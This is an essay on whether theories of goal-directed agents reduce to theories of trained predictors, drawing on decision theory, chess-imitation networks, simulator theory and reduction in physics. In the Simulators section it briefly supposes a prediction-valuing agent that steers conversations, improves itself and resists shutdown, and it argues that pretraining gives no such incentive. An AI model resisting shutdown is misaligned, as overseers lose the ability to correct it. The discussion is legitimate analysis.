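# Whether theories of goal-directed agents reduce to theories of trained predictors

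## The two theories and what it means for one to reduce to the other

Agent foundations is the branch of AI safety research that studies what a goal-directed, intelligent system is, however it is built. Its usual answer, the theory of agents, comes from economics and decision theory. In this theory, the system has beliefs about the world and a utility function that assigns a number to each outcome, and it chooses the action with the highest expected utility. A newer body of work, the theory of predictors, starts from systems, mainly language models, that are trained to assign high probability to data. It studies what happens when someone samples from their predictions or acts on them. These systems can plan and pursue goals in the text they produce, although nobody wrote a goal into them. This raises the question of whether the theory of agents follows from the theory of predictors approximately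 and within well-defined limits, as Newton's mechanics follows from Einstein's for slow bodies.

Suppose one neural network is trained to imitate the chess moves of grandmasters, and another is trained to win by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and reward. This example comes from the discussion beneath *Agents, Tools and Simulators* (2025), an essay from the AI Safety Camp research programme. Both networks play well and appear to want to win. But the imitator also reproduces a grandmaster's mistakes wherever they are likely, while the other network tries to win from every position.

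Dziwniel and Lu (2026) measured this below grandmaster level in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*. They trained a network on 1.8 billion positions, mostly from games between people rated 1200 to 2500 on the site Lichess. The network received the board, the players' ratings and the state of both clocks. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. In the same positions the network, sampling its moves from its predicted probabilities, blundered on 11.4%. When the researchers kept the boards the same but changed the clock readings to show plenty of time, the network's rate fell to 9.0%. So the network was able to play those positions better, but it played them badly when the clock was low because people short of time do.

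A chess network trained to win can also be a trained predictor. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used one architecture both to predict human moves and to play strong chess. Trained on human games, the network predicted the move the person played 57.1% of the time. Trained for strength and installed in the engine Leela Chess Zero, it added over 100 points to the engine's Elo rating and helped it beat Stockfish, the usual champion, in several tournaments. This second network was also trained to predict. Leela uses the same method as the earlier program AlphaZero. It plays against itself, a tree search looks ahead from each position, and the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. Monroe and colleagues trained their network on a fixed collection of such games, as one would on any dataset. Playing its top-ranked move without any search,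 it solved 93.5% of 10,000 chess puzzles. The main difference between the two networks is that one predicts the moves of people playing against the clock, while the other predicts the results of a search for the best move.

### The theory of agents

In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) lays out the parts of the theory. At each step the world is in some state z, which the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives an observation x, chooses an action a, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's world-model describes this process using a probability distribution p that connects states with observations, and a transition rule T(z′ | z, a) that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The agent's belief is a probability distribution over possible current states. Its policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action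 after each history h of observations and actions.

Belief changes in two moves. First the agent pushes its old belief through the transition rule, which yields a forecast of the new state. Then the observation arrives, and by Bayes's rule the agent raises the weight of the states that made this observation likely and lowers the weight of the others. A world-model and a policy together assign a probability to every complete trajectory τ, meaning every possible course of states, observations and actions. Add a utility function u(τ), and the rule for choosing is a single line:

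choose the policy π that maximises E[u(τ)],

where the expectation runs over the agent's own probabilities. Those may be wrong. Levine imagines a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as the customer's address. The drone's goal is harmless and its choice is faultless by its own lights, and it sets the pizza down in traffic.

Why expect anything to behave like this? The classic answer is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. If lottery L gives outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, its expected utility is

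EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

The theorem puts four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
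- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, it stays so when the agent faces each of them mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of u. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) contains a computer-checked proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how preferences determine utilities. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The example assigns Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. If the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. On a scale from 1 to 5, its utility would be 4. The preferences fix everything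 except the zero point and the unit. If a utility function u represents them, au + b does too for any positive a. For the same reason, the theorem gives no way to compare different agents' utilities.

The theorem proves less than its reputation suggests, partly because it takes the probabilities as given, as if every choice were a bet on a fair wheel. Leonard Savage's later theorem, from 1954, uses more axioms to derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences as well.

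Nor does the theorem say that anybody satisfies the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices that trips many people up. In the first, they may take $2,400 for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. In the second, they may have a 34% chance of $2,400 or a 33% chance of $2,500, and now many go for the larger prize. Write both preferences out. The first requires

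0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0),

and the second requires the same inequality the other way round. No utility function over sums of money fits both. A network that predicts human choices well will have to reproduce this pattern, so an accurate predictor of people can break the Independence axiom simply by being accurate.

Writers on AI safety have often cited the theorem to claim that a system which does not maximise expected utility will end up worse off by its own standards. Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, objects that the theorem contains no such claim. The claim rests on separate "money-pump" arguments. In the argument for Transitivity, someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will pay a little at each exchange and end up back at A with less money. Completeness is harder to defend this way. A person might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and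 a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so their preferences must leave the two unranked. Such a person could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and lose a dollar. They can prevent this loss by never picking something worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley shows that an agent which knows what offers are coming, and whose strict preferences are transitive, can follow that rule without ever acting against a preference. The agent can therefore avoid the loss despite having incomplete preferences and no utility function.

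Levine gives a milder reason to expect utility maximisers. Competition tends to weed out agents with exploitable habits, and reinforcement learning scores behaviour with a number, which builds an objective into training. This seems the better argument. Unlike a theorem about preferences, though, it is an expectation about selection and training, so it could be true of some systems and false of others.

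AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* repeats an old observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the theory of agents risks fitting everything. A creature that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that rewards those twitches. In the notation above, any policy that names one action for each history is optimal under the utility function that gives 1 to the trajectories that follow it and 0 to all the rest. The theory makes predictions only when someone restricts the utility function, for instance to checkmates, money or delivered pizzas, and holds it fixed across situations. This restricted version is the one worth deriving from a theory of predictors, because the unrestricted version follows from any theory.

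### The theory of predictors

A language model takes a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Multiplying the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens of a text x yields s(x), the probability it assigns to the whole text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the model to lower the log loss, which is the average of −log s(x) over a huge body of human writing. The log loss is small when the model assigns high probability to what people wrote.

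Write r for the true distribution of human writing. Then

average log loss = KL(r‖s) + H(r).

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(r(x)/s(x)) over texts x drawn from r. It is never negative, and it is zero only when s and r are the same distribution. The second term, H(r), is the entropy of human writing, which measures how unpredictable that writing is and does not depend on the model. Changing the model can therefore lower the log loss only by moving its distribution closer to the human one.

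A made-up chess position shows how this differs from maximising utility. Suppose 70% of players find the right move and 30% fall into a trap. A network that predicts 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.611 (in natural logarithms), which is the entropy of the players' moves. A network that puts 90% on the right move has a loss of 0.765, and the extra 0.154 is its KL divergence from the players. According to the theory of agents, a player should choose the right move with probability one, but a network that predicts that move with probability one has an infinite loss the first time somebody falls into the trap.

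A predictor produces behaviour through a loop. The model gives its probabilities for the next token, a program samples one token from them and appends it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. With the same network, a program that always took the top-ranked move instead of sampling would never fall into the trap above. So determining a policy requires both a predictor and a rule for turning its probabilities into actions.

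Whoever writes the prompt, the opening text, steers what follows. The model's probability for a continuation is the conditional probability given the prompt, which equals the probability of the prompt and continuation together divided by the probability of the prompt. For a good predictor, the prompt is evidence about what kind of document this is and who is writing it. One model can therefore continue a physics lecture, a quarrel or a confession, each with a different apparent author. Some theorists call the model a simulator and these apparent authors simulated characters.

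The chess networks show the same thing with simpler conditions. In 2020 McIlroy-Young and colleagues, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, retrained an AlphaZero-style network on human games, making nine versions, one for each band of player ratings. Each version predicted moves best for players rated near its own band. Later networks take the rating as an input, so one network covers the whole range, and Dziwniel and Lu added the clock as another input. They also trained an otherwise identical network without the clock. It blundered in 9.5% of the critical positions, less often than humans do when short of time, and it played somewhat more weakly than they do when they have plenty of time. A predictor that lacks a relevant fact averages over the possibilities, and that average may not resemble any actual player.

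A language model that has had only pretraining is called a base model. The assistants people use have also gone through further stages, together called post-training. Levine lists training to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences, training to shape the model's character, and reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a program can check. The leading systems of 2026 are trained in this sequence. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that next-token prediction is the primary way of pretraining them. Reinforcement learning still plays an important part.

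Reinforcement learning in post-training makes actions more probable when they earned a high reward, which reintroduces a number to maximise. The model still outputs a probability for each token, but these probabilities no longer estimate how any existing body of text would continue. So the theory of predictors applies most directly to base models, and extending it to assistants requires separate evidence. The theory of agents does not automatically apply to assistants either, because a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its utility function. Levine cites experiments in which trained systems pursued something else once their surroundings changed.

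### What reduction means

Philosophers of science base most of their account of how one theory can be derived from another on Ernest Nagel's work from the 1940s onward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics*, Nagel required that the laws of the reduced theory be deducible from those of the other theory plus some auxiliary assumptions. Where the reduced theory uses terms that the other lacks, he also required bridge rules to connect the vocabularies. The textbook bridge rule equates the temperature of a gas with the average kinetic energy of its molecules. For agents and predictors, "utility" is the obvious term that needs a bridge rule, and one candidate equates it with the logarithm of a probability. Nagel insisted that, unless the reduction is trivial, bridge rules are hypotheses that must be supported by evidence rather than laid down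 by definition.

Strict deduction almost never works, even in the standard examples. Under Galileo's law, a falling body near the ground accelerates at a constant rate. In Newton's theory, the acceleration depends on the distance from the Earth's centre, so it is about 0.003% lower 100 metres up and about 11% lower at 400 kilometres. The two theories contradict each other, so neither can be deduced from the other. Kenneth Schaffner proposed in 1967 that one instead deduces a corrected version of the old theory. The corrected version should predict better than the original in almost all cases, stay close to it, and show where the original went wrong and why it did as well as it did. Critics reply that "close" is vague, which is true unless one specifies a number, as one can for Galileo's law.

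John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim's much weaker standard for reduction does not justify continued use of the old theory in any domain. It requires only that the new theory account for every observation the old one accounts for, and do so more economically. The replacement of phlogiston by oxygen also meets this standard, and chemists discarded the phlogiston theory. Continued use of an old theory is justified only if a structural link to the new theory guarantees the old one's success in a known range. The practical value of reducing the theory of agents would be to establish when one can treat a trained predictor as having beliefs and a utility function and rely on what follows.

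Thomas Nickles described a different route in 1973, in which one recovers an older, narrower theory from a wider one by taking a limit. The wider theory's equations turn into the narrower theory's as some quantity goes to zero or infinity. Sometimes, though, the behaviour at the limit differs in character from the behaviour on the way there. In thermodynamics, water boils at a sharp point, and the corresponding mathematical function jumps. In the statistical theory of molecules, the function stays continuous for any finite number of molecules and jumps only when the number is infinite. Robert Batterman counts such cases as failures of reduction. Others answer that a very large finite system already behaves almost exactly like the infinite one, which is enough to explain how real water boils. The second view seems right for practical purposes, so a proof about infinite data or unlimited computation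 is useful only if something similar already holds for large finite systems.

Another old objection is that pain can occur in both human and octopus brains, which are built very differently, so no single bridge rule ties "pain" to one kind of brain state. The same problem might arise for goals, since "wanting to win" might occur in a search program, a network that imitates one, and a person. In *Reduction as an A Posteriori Relation*, Rosaler answers the objection by counting one theory as reduced to another if the second can model, at least as accurately, all the real behaviour that the first models well. Different systems may then need different translations between the theories. Whether the match is good enough depends partly on the facts, because we cannot determine by mathematics alone where the old theory succeeded or how precisely. In earlier work, Rosaler also argued that reductions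 in physics usually relate two models of one kind of system rather than two whole theories.

That more modest aim fits here because the theory of agents can cover a thermostat, a wasp and a hand-written chess program, none of which was trained to predict text. At most, the theory of predictors could yield an account of agents that arise in trained predictors or that act on their predictions.

Physicists and philosophers use "reduces" in opposite directions. Physicists say that relativity reduces to Newtonian mechanics at low speed, while philosophers say that Newtonian mechanics reduces to relativity. This report uses the philosophers' sense, in which the narrower theory reduces to the wider one. The proposal is that the theory of agents reduces, approximately and within some range of application, to the theory of predictors.

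### Kinetic energy as a worked case

Newton's formula for the energy of motion of a body with mass m and speed v is ½mv². In special relativity it is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ, the Lorentz factor, is 1/√(1 − (v/c)²). The formulas look unrelated until one expands γ as a series:

γ = 1 + ½(v/c)² + ⅜(v/c)⁴ + …

Subtracting 1 from the series and multiplying by mc² leaves ½mv², Newton's formula, as the first term, and the remaining terms are the formula's error. At low speeds this error is about ¾(v/c)² of Newton's value, so dividing the speed by ten makes the relative error a hundred times smaller. The limit takes (v/c)² to zero because (v/c)² is a pure number, so the limit does not depend on the units of speed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Intertheory Relations in Physics* point out.

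| Speed | Relativistic energy (in units of mc²) | Newton's value | Newton too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 0.0000500 | 0.00005 | 0.008% |
| 0.1c | 0.005038 | 0.005 | 0.8% |
| 0.5c | 0.155 | 0.125 | 19% |
| 0.9c | 1.294 | 0.405 | 69% |

At a tenth of the speed of light, far faster than any rocket, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is still accurate to within 1%. At nine tenths, the true energy is about 3.2 times Newton's figure. Relativity also explains why Newton's formula fails. As v approaches c, the Lorentz factor grows without bound, so no finite amount of energy can bring a body to the speed of light. Newton's formula, which does not contain c, puts the energy required at only ½mc².

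Whether 0.8% is close enough is a separate question, and this is Rosaler's point about facts. An error of that size would be acceptable in most engineering but would ruin a precise experiment on fast particles, so we have to specify what the old theory was good for before we can judge the error.

### Four tests

The physics case has four features that an approximate reduction of the theory of agents would also need.

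1. A translation of terms. Someone must say what in a trained predictor corresponds to belief, to utility and to choice, and must say it before looking at the behaviour in question. A utility function fitted afterwards is the twitching creature's utility function again.

2. A stated range. For Newton it is v much smaller than c. For predictors it has to name the kind of system (a base model or a post-trained assistant), the way its predictions become actions, and the situations it will meet. The chess imitator was tested on positions from ordinary games between people, and its scores there do not say how it would fare in positions that people never reach.

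3. An error that shrinks as some quantity approaches a limit. The invented trap position offers a toy version. If 70% of the players find the right move, a perfect predictor that samples its moves departs from the utility maximiser 30% of the time. If 99% find it, the departure is 1%, and it vanishes as the players become perfect. The limit concerns the skill of the players in the data, and better prediction of the weaker players does nothing to bring it nearer.

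4. An explanation, from inside the wider theory, of why the narrower one fails outside its range. In the toy version it is easy to give: log loss rewards the network for matching the players, mistakes included. The explanation should also forecast which way the failure will go, as relativity forecasts that Newton's energies will always be too low.

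## Conceptual arguments about where each theory applies

The theory of agents applies to systems based on what they do, whatever they are made of. Arbital's *Standard agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work, lists a world-model, a utility function and choice by expected consequences. An ideal agent would update by Bayes's rule and consider every action. Since no real system has the computing power for that, the entry also includes "bounded" agents, which use methods that need less computation. This broader definition covers animals, people and perhaps language models, but the theory predicts less as it allows more shortcuts.

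*Discovering Agents* defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A mouse looking for cheese meets this definition because it would take another route if it knew that the ice had become more slippery.

The chess networks illustrate this test. Suppose the rules changed so that stalemate counted as a win for the player who forced it. If retrained from scratch, a program that learns by playing itself would start to aim for stalemates. A network retrained from scratch on the old human games would play as before, but it would also aim for stalemates if its training games came from people who knew the new rule. Because the imitator's aims change only when those people's aims do, it is not an agent by this test, although it reproduces the play of people who are.

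The theory of predictors applies to any system trained to assign high probability to data. Because this definition concerns training and the definition of a goal-directed agent concerns behaviour, a system can meet both.

### The rule and what it generates

janus (2022), in *Simulators*, gave the best-known account of how a predictor can produce agents without being one. janus is the pseudonym of a researcher then at the company Conjecture, who had used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to generate texts up to hundreds of pages long. The account separates a rule from the things that develop according to it. The laws of physics govern a falling rock and also a student sitting an exam. If the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the course. In the same way, the language model is the rule, and the characters are patterns that appear when a program applies it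 over and over. A wrong answer from one character is poor evidence about what another prompt would draw from the same model.

These characters are odd agents. One scene may contain several with opposing aims, and they disappear when the scene changes. An ambitious villain may plan well and still be ruined by a careless mistake, as often happens in stories. The model assigns this downfall a high probability even though the villain is trying to avoid it, so the model cannot have the villain's goals.

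janus generalises this into a "prediction orthogonality thesis": a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The argument has two steps. An older thesis in AI safety holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If such agents can exist, a good enough predictor can in principle predict them. It can also predict incompetent agents, and things that are not agents at all, such as the weather. Hence lower log loss does not have to make either the network or its characters better at achieving goals.

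A utility function also describes the whole network poorly. The people in the training data want incompatible things, and many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, do not serve anyone's goal. Log loss rewards the model for spreading its probability over the possible next tokens, whereas a utility maximiser would choose the best action.

Some users of these models describe the network as an agent that only cares about playing roles, and one can write down a utility function for an ideal predictor. But janus points out that an agent that valued accurate prediction should want text that is easier to predict. It should steer conversations towards predictable topics, try to improve itself and resist being switched off. Pretraining gives no reason to expect any of this, since the model's outputs never affect the text it sees next. janus concedes in a footnote that training can reward a computation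 at one token for helping with later tokens, so the model is not wholly short-sighted. But this is planning within a given text, and it gives the model no incentive to change which texts it receives.

The argument assumes that training produced a network that only predicts. Low log loss does not establish this, because it is weak evidence of how the network works inside. Some prediction problems also require more than any author could do. For example, a web page might list products of two large primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to multiply, which is easy, but a model that predicts the factors from the product has to factorise it. To do well on such text, a network may need search methods that none of its characters have. So "neutral rule" describes the pretraining objective better than it describes every network that might satisfy that objective.

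janus also compares the model with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to their neighbours, and the comparison shows why this account invites a reduction. One pattern in the game, the glider, consists of five live cells and moves one square diagonally every four steps. Anyone can derive that law from the rule of the game. The derivation also gives the law's range (the glider must have empty space around it) and explains how the law fails (the glider hits something). If goal-directed characters are to a language model what gliders are to the Game of Life, the theory of agents might follow from the theory of predictors for suitable prompts. But the rule of the Game of Life fits in two lines, and a language model's rule is spread over billions of learned numbers. *Simulators* supplies the analogy and leaves the derivation to others.

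### Agents and simulators as ways of compressing behaviour

The AI Safety Camp group that compared the two chess networks also tried to define the terms. Under its definitions, an agent's behaviour compresses into its consequences, a simulator's into the rules of the system it models, and a tool's into what it allows its user to do. "Tool" thus describes a relation, so a donkey can be a farmer's tool and still have drives of its own. An agent must also do things for the sake of other things, which rules out water, even though it reliably ends up at the bottom of a hill. The group accepts that people are impure agents by this standard, since much of what they do does not compress into its consequences.

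Compression here means the shortest description that still predicts the behaviour. The group leaves this informal, but log loss can measure part of it, because a model's log loss in bits is the space someone needs to record the data with the model's help. In the invented trap from earlier, 70% of players find the right move. Recording what each player did takes an average of 0.88 bits with a model that has the 70–30 split, and 2.00 bits with a model on which players aim for the right move and slip 1% of the time. The second model may still be much shorter to state. If a table of human error rates takes a million bits more to write down, and every position resembles this one, the table gives a shorter total description only after about 890,000 moves. "They are trying to win" is therefore the better compression for someone who watches a few games, but not for someone who must account for several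 million moves.

This makes the two categories overlap by design, and the group describes two ways they can mix. In a layered case, one sits inside the other. A hunter who pictures where the deer will run is an agent containing a simulation. A language model that writes a novel is a simulator containing agents, and those characters may in turn imagine what the others will do. In an entangled case, a single process simulates several futures and selects one by how much that future favours some outcome. The group regards base models as layered, with the simulator on the outside, and thinks post-training entangles the simulator with the agent because it trains the model to prefer some outputs over others.

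Theories of agents seem most likely to reduce to theories of predictors in the layered case with the simulator outside, because the data that shaped the predictor also shaped the character's aims. In an entangled system, the standard the system uses to select comes from something other than that data, and it can't be inferred from how well the system predicts text.

One risk of the layered picture is that someone who believes a language model is a simulator can protect that belief from almost any result. If the model lies, they can say it was playing a liar. In their essay on method, *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, Petillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) give criteria for telling a legitimate refinement of a theory from an ad hoc patch. A legitimate refinement makes new, testable predictions, uncovers something simpler underneath, connects the theory with others and widens its scope.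 It also explains why the original theory worked within its limits and failed beyond them, as Einstein's physics does for Newton's. An ad hoc patch explains the evidence only afterwards and makes the theory more complicated and more isolated. Their example is epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions. They also ask whether a change feels natural, which seems the weakest criterion, since epicycles satisfied astronomers for centuries.

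Simulator theory did not do well on the first of these criteria in 2025. Petillo and colleagues list its large predictions: AI based on language models should be less prone to single-minded optimisation than the theory of agents suggests, misuse and poor steering may be worse problems than people had thought, and training that produces agents could reverse this. On small predictions that someone could easily check, they write only that "further research is needed". The finding that the chess network blundered more when its clock ran low is the right kind of result, since the theory predicts that a network will copy even mistakes it could avoid. The "persona selection model", which holds that post-training selects one character for the predictor to play, makes further predictions about assistants.

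### Whether language models are evidence about agents

Many researchers in agent foundations think they can learn little from present language models. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, explains why the field runs so few experiments. The field studies agency in general, in any material, and the most important case is a powerful agent, which does not exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for study. Altair expects nothing useful from experiments on current models because they do not display this kind of agency. Altair compares the field's work to that of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

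Altair also describes the problem in a way that is close to a reduction. Scientists ordinarily observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it, but with AI, Altair writes, we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and want to know which phenomena they will produce. For example, we might ask what fraction of systems will come to seek power or resources as a means to other goals. Answering that for systems trained by prediction would require deriving claims about agents from facts about predictors.

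*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023) argues that both sides in the dispute over AI risk are right, but about different kinds of systems. The older arguments concern systems that model the world and plot to change it as people do, but with more power and stranger values. The reassuring evidence concerns whatever current training methods produce. In its view, calling both "AI" hides the difference, and studying language models to learn about such agents would be like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a person.

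That essay predicted that language models would not become agents even if developers made them a thousand times larger with the same training, and that the limit that kept them from being dangerous would also keep them from making great scientific discoveries. Systems built on language models have since made major discoveries in mathematics, so the prediction about ability failed for language models in general. Reinforcement learning may have turned these systems into agents, in which case some systems developed from predictors are now evidence about agency. Alternatively, great ability may not require the kind of agency the essay described, in which case the older theory covers fewer powerful systems than its defenders thought. Either way, the claim that the two classes barely overlap is harder to defend than it was in 2023, though it may still be true of base models.

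A commenter on the essay suggested that a single run of a language model's network, which produces one token, may be too shallow for real planning, but that the model could still plan at length in the text it writes. The commenter thought it about 15% likely that AI could automate research while single runs remained this limited, and another commenter put the chance much higher. In such a system, the planning would happen in the generated text, which is where *Simulators* places the agents.

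Critics of agent foundations also object that the field has not connected its idealised agents to any real system. Under Altair's essay, one commenter points out that people and AI models are both partly goal-directed and available for study, and that anyone can query the models cheaply. The commenter asks why we should trust a theory of agency about the first powerful AI if it explains nothing about people or current models. Another compares the field to string theory, which also studies things that experiments can't reach.

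Defenders reply that Einstein, Turing and others reached deep results by thought alone. The critics answer that people remember those cases because they worked, that most mathematics is never applied, and that physicists later tested Einstein's theories. The critics have the stronger argument, because the successes show that theory can come before testing but give no reason to skip it.

Altair accepts most of that, but says in the same discussion that the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After about three years of work there is no such theory, and it might take a few more years. This aim is in tension with the claim that present models do not show the phenomenon, because a theory that makes predictions about weak and partial agents must cover them, or at least specify how far outside its range they fall. One commenter cited a correct forecast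 of how well language models would continue certain computer-generated sequences, but that forecast is about prediction and does not involve goals.

### The assumptions a reduction needs

Critics say the older theory makes three assumptions. The first is that a system's decision procedure can be separated from its world-model and attached to a different one. The second is that the decision procedure is much shorter to describe than the world-model, and that people can understand it. The third is that decision procedures approach a single ideal as systems become more capable. The critics argue that language models violate all three, because one network holds everything, concepts such as cause and hypothesis are learned along with the rest, and larger models have become harder to understand without their choices coming to fit any simple theory.

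The attribution is partly unfair. Levine's notation uses separate symbols for beliefs, policy and utility, but this does not imply that the machine has a separate part for each, and Arbital's entry allows for agents that fall short of the ideal. More importantly, a reduction does not need all three assumptions as the critics state them.

A reduction requires beliefs and goals to be separable in the network's behaviour, but no part of the network has to store the goal. Similarly, temperature helps predict what a gas will do, although no single molecule has a temperature. If a prompt tells a character that the bridge is out, the character should take another road to the same town, and changing the character's beliefs while keeping its utility function fixed should be enough to predict the new route. If every new fact requires a new utility function, the reduction has failed.

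The *shortness* condition has to hold in some form, because a utility function that takes as long to state as the behaviour it explains predicts nothing new, like the twitching creature's function. But only the goal has to be short, and the process that produces the choices can be arbitrarily complicated.

*Convergence on an ideal.* In the older theory, a system approaches the ideal as it becomes more capable. Better prediction does not have that effect, as the invented trap showed. What matters there is the skill of the people in the data, and with many possible authors it also matters how clearly the prompt identifies the writer. A simple model combines the two. Suppose various kinds of author g could be writing the text, and an author of kind g chooses actions by the policy π_g. An ideal predictor that has seen the history h then gives the next action the probability

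π(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) π_g(a | h),

which averages the authors' policies, weighted by how likely each author is. Suppose one kind of author has probability P(g | h) and fails to take the best action for its goal with probability ε. A program that samples from the predictor will miss that best action with a probability of at most

1 − P(g | h)(1 − ε).

If the prompt identifies the author with 95% certainty and the author errs 2% of the time, the bound is 6.9%. It falls to zero when the author's identity is certain and the author makes no mistakes. The bound covers only one action. Over a longer run, the sampled actions become part of the history and introduce further errors.

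In the same model, the theory of agents fails when the prompt is vague. If half the possible authors want to win and half want to lose, the predictor plays to win half the time and to lose the other half. Under the theory of agents, choosing at random between two actions can be optimal only if they have equal expected utility. The utility function that fits this behaviour therefore describes a player who is indifferent between winning and losing, even though every author in the data strongly prefers one or the other.

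### Four positions on how the theories are related

| Position | Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | Agents are some of the things that predictors generate | Goals that persist in a network whichever character it is generating |
| Separate subjects | The two theories cover different systems | A system whose behaviour both theories predict well |
| Lenses | Both are ways of describing a system, and one picks the more useful | A derivation that settles in advance where each will work |
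| Component | Prediction is a part of agency | Capable agents that contain no predictive model |

*Simulators* suggests the special-case view, the only one of the four under which the reduction works as proposed. But the reduction covers only agents that appear in a predictor's output. A program that learned chess by playing itself never imitated a player, so its wish to win, if that is the right term, needs another explanation. If the theories have separate subjects, as argued in the 2023 essay, there are no shared cases in which to derive one from the other. Defenders of that position now have to explain assistants, which begin as predictors and go on to carry out long tasks.

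Petillo and colleagues treat "agent" and "simulator" as lenses, idealised types that real systems mix. This view has some merit, because whether a system counts as pursuing a goal depends partly on what one decides to call a goal. But it is hard to stop there, because someone about to rely on an AI system wants to know in advance which lens will mislead. An account of why each lens works where it does would already go much of the way towards reducing one theory to the other.

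On the component view, the inclusion is reversed, and predictors are parts of agents. An agent needs to forecast the results of its actions, so a predictor supplies its beliefs, and several theorems show that agents capable enough at a wide range of tasks must contain a predictive model. This is compatible with the special-case view, because a system that produces agents can produce ones that make predictions themselves. Physics produced brains that predict what other people will do, and a language model can generate a character, such as a general, who guesses the enemy's next move.

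The component view makes the gap in the reduction easier to see. An agent has a utility function as well as beliefs, and where the utility function comes from depends on the agent. For a character in a base model's text, it comes from the people whose choices the model learned to predict. For a program that searches a predictor's forecasts for the best outcome, it comes from the programmer, and for an assistant, part of it comes from the rewards used in post-training. The theory of predictors could account for both the beliefs and the utility function only in the character's case.

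## Derivations that rewrite utility as probability

A utility function gives each outcome a score, a predictor gives it a probability, and a logarithm converts one into the other. Several derivations use this to write an agent's goal as a probability distribution. They provide a candidate for the bridge rule between utility and log probability. The most useful of them also has an error that shrinks towards a limit.

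### A goal written as a distribution

In the survey for mathematicians, Levine sets the utility maximiser beside an "active predictor", a picture of agency from theoretical neuroscience. In place of a utility function it has a goal distribution g, which gives high probability to the observations the agent would like to receive. The surprise of an observation x, measured against g, is −log g(x). Now let the utility of a trajectory τ with N observations be

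u(τ) = log g(x₁) + log g(x₂) + … + log g(x_N).

Expected utility is then the negative of expected surprise, so a policy that maximises expected utility also minimises expected surprise. Levine's example is a creature whose g puts nearly all its probability on a body temperature of 37°C. A lower temperature would be surprising under g, so the creature puts on a coat when it is cold.

Utility can also be translated into probability. Given any utility u(x) on a finite set of observations, let g(x) = exp(u(x))/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u(x)) over all the observations, so that the probabilities add up to one. Then log g(x) = u(x) − log Z, and subtracting the same constant everywhere does not change the agent's choices. This covers utilities that add up over time and depend only on what the agent observes. It does not cover someone who wants to see three cities once each, because the value of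 seeing a city depends on whether they have already seen it. That preference would need a distribution over whole trips.

However, preferences alone do not determine g. They fix a utility function only up to au + b, and while adding b leaves g unchanged, multiplying by a changes it, so g also depends on the unit chosen for utility. In the holiday example, utilities of 0, 0.75 and 1 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff give probabilities of 17%, 36% and 47%. Utilities of 1, 4 and 5 represent the same preferences but give 1%, 27% and 72%.

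It is also easy to misread g as a forecast of what the agent will do. Suppose a policy brings about observations with distribution Q. Its expected surprise is

−Σ_x Q(x) log g(x) = KL(Q‖g) + H(Q),

which is the formula for a language model's log loss, with Q in the place of human writing and g in the place of the model. But pretraining holds the human writing fixed and adjusts the model, and the best the model can do is match the writing. An agent's g stays fixed while its actions change Q, and the best it can do is make its favourite observation certain. With the first set of probabilities above, a traveller who always goes to Cardiff has an expected surprise of 0.76. One who picks destinations at random in the proportions of g has 1.03. So the two theories share an expression and optimise different parts of it.

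In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Daniel Filan raised a version of this worry with Kulveit, who leads a research group on the alignment of complex systems. Filan said that beliefs should change to fit the world, while desires should lead us to change the world to fit them. Kulveit replied that the brain could use the same machinery for both, with the difference arising at its boundary, where muscles can move to remove a mismatch but the light receptors in the eye cannot. He may be right about brains, but for the reduction his answer means that a good forecast becomes a goal only when something in the system holds it fixed and acts on it.

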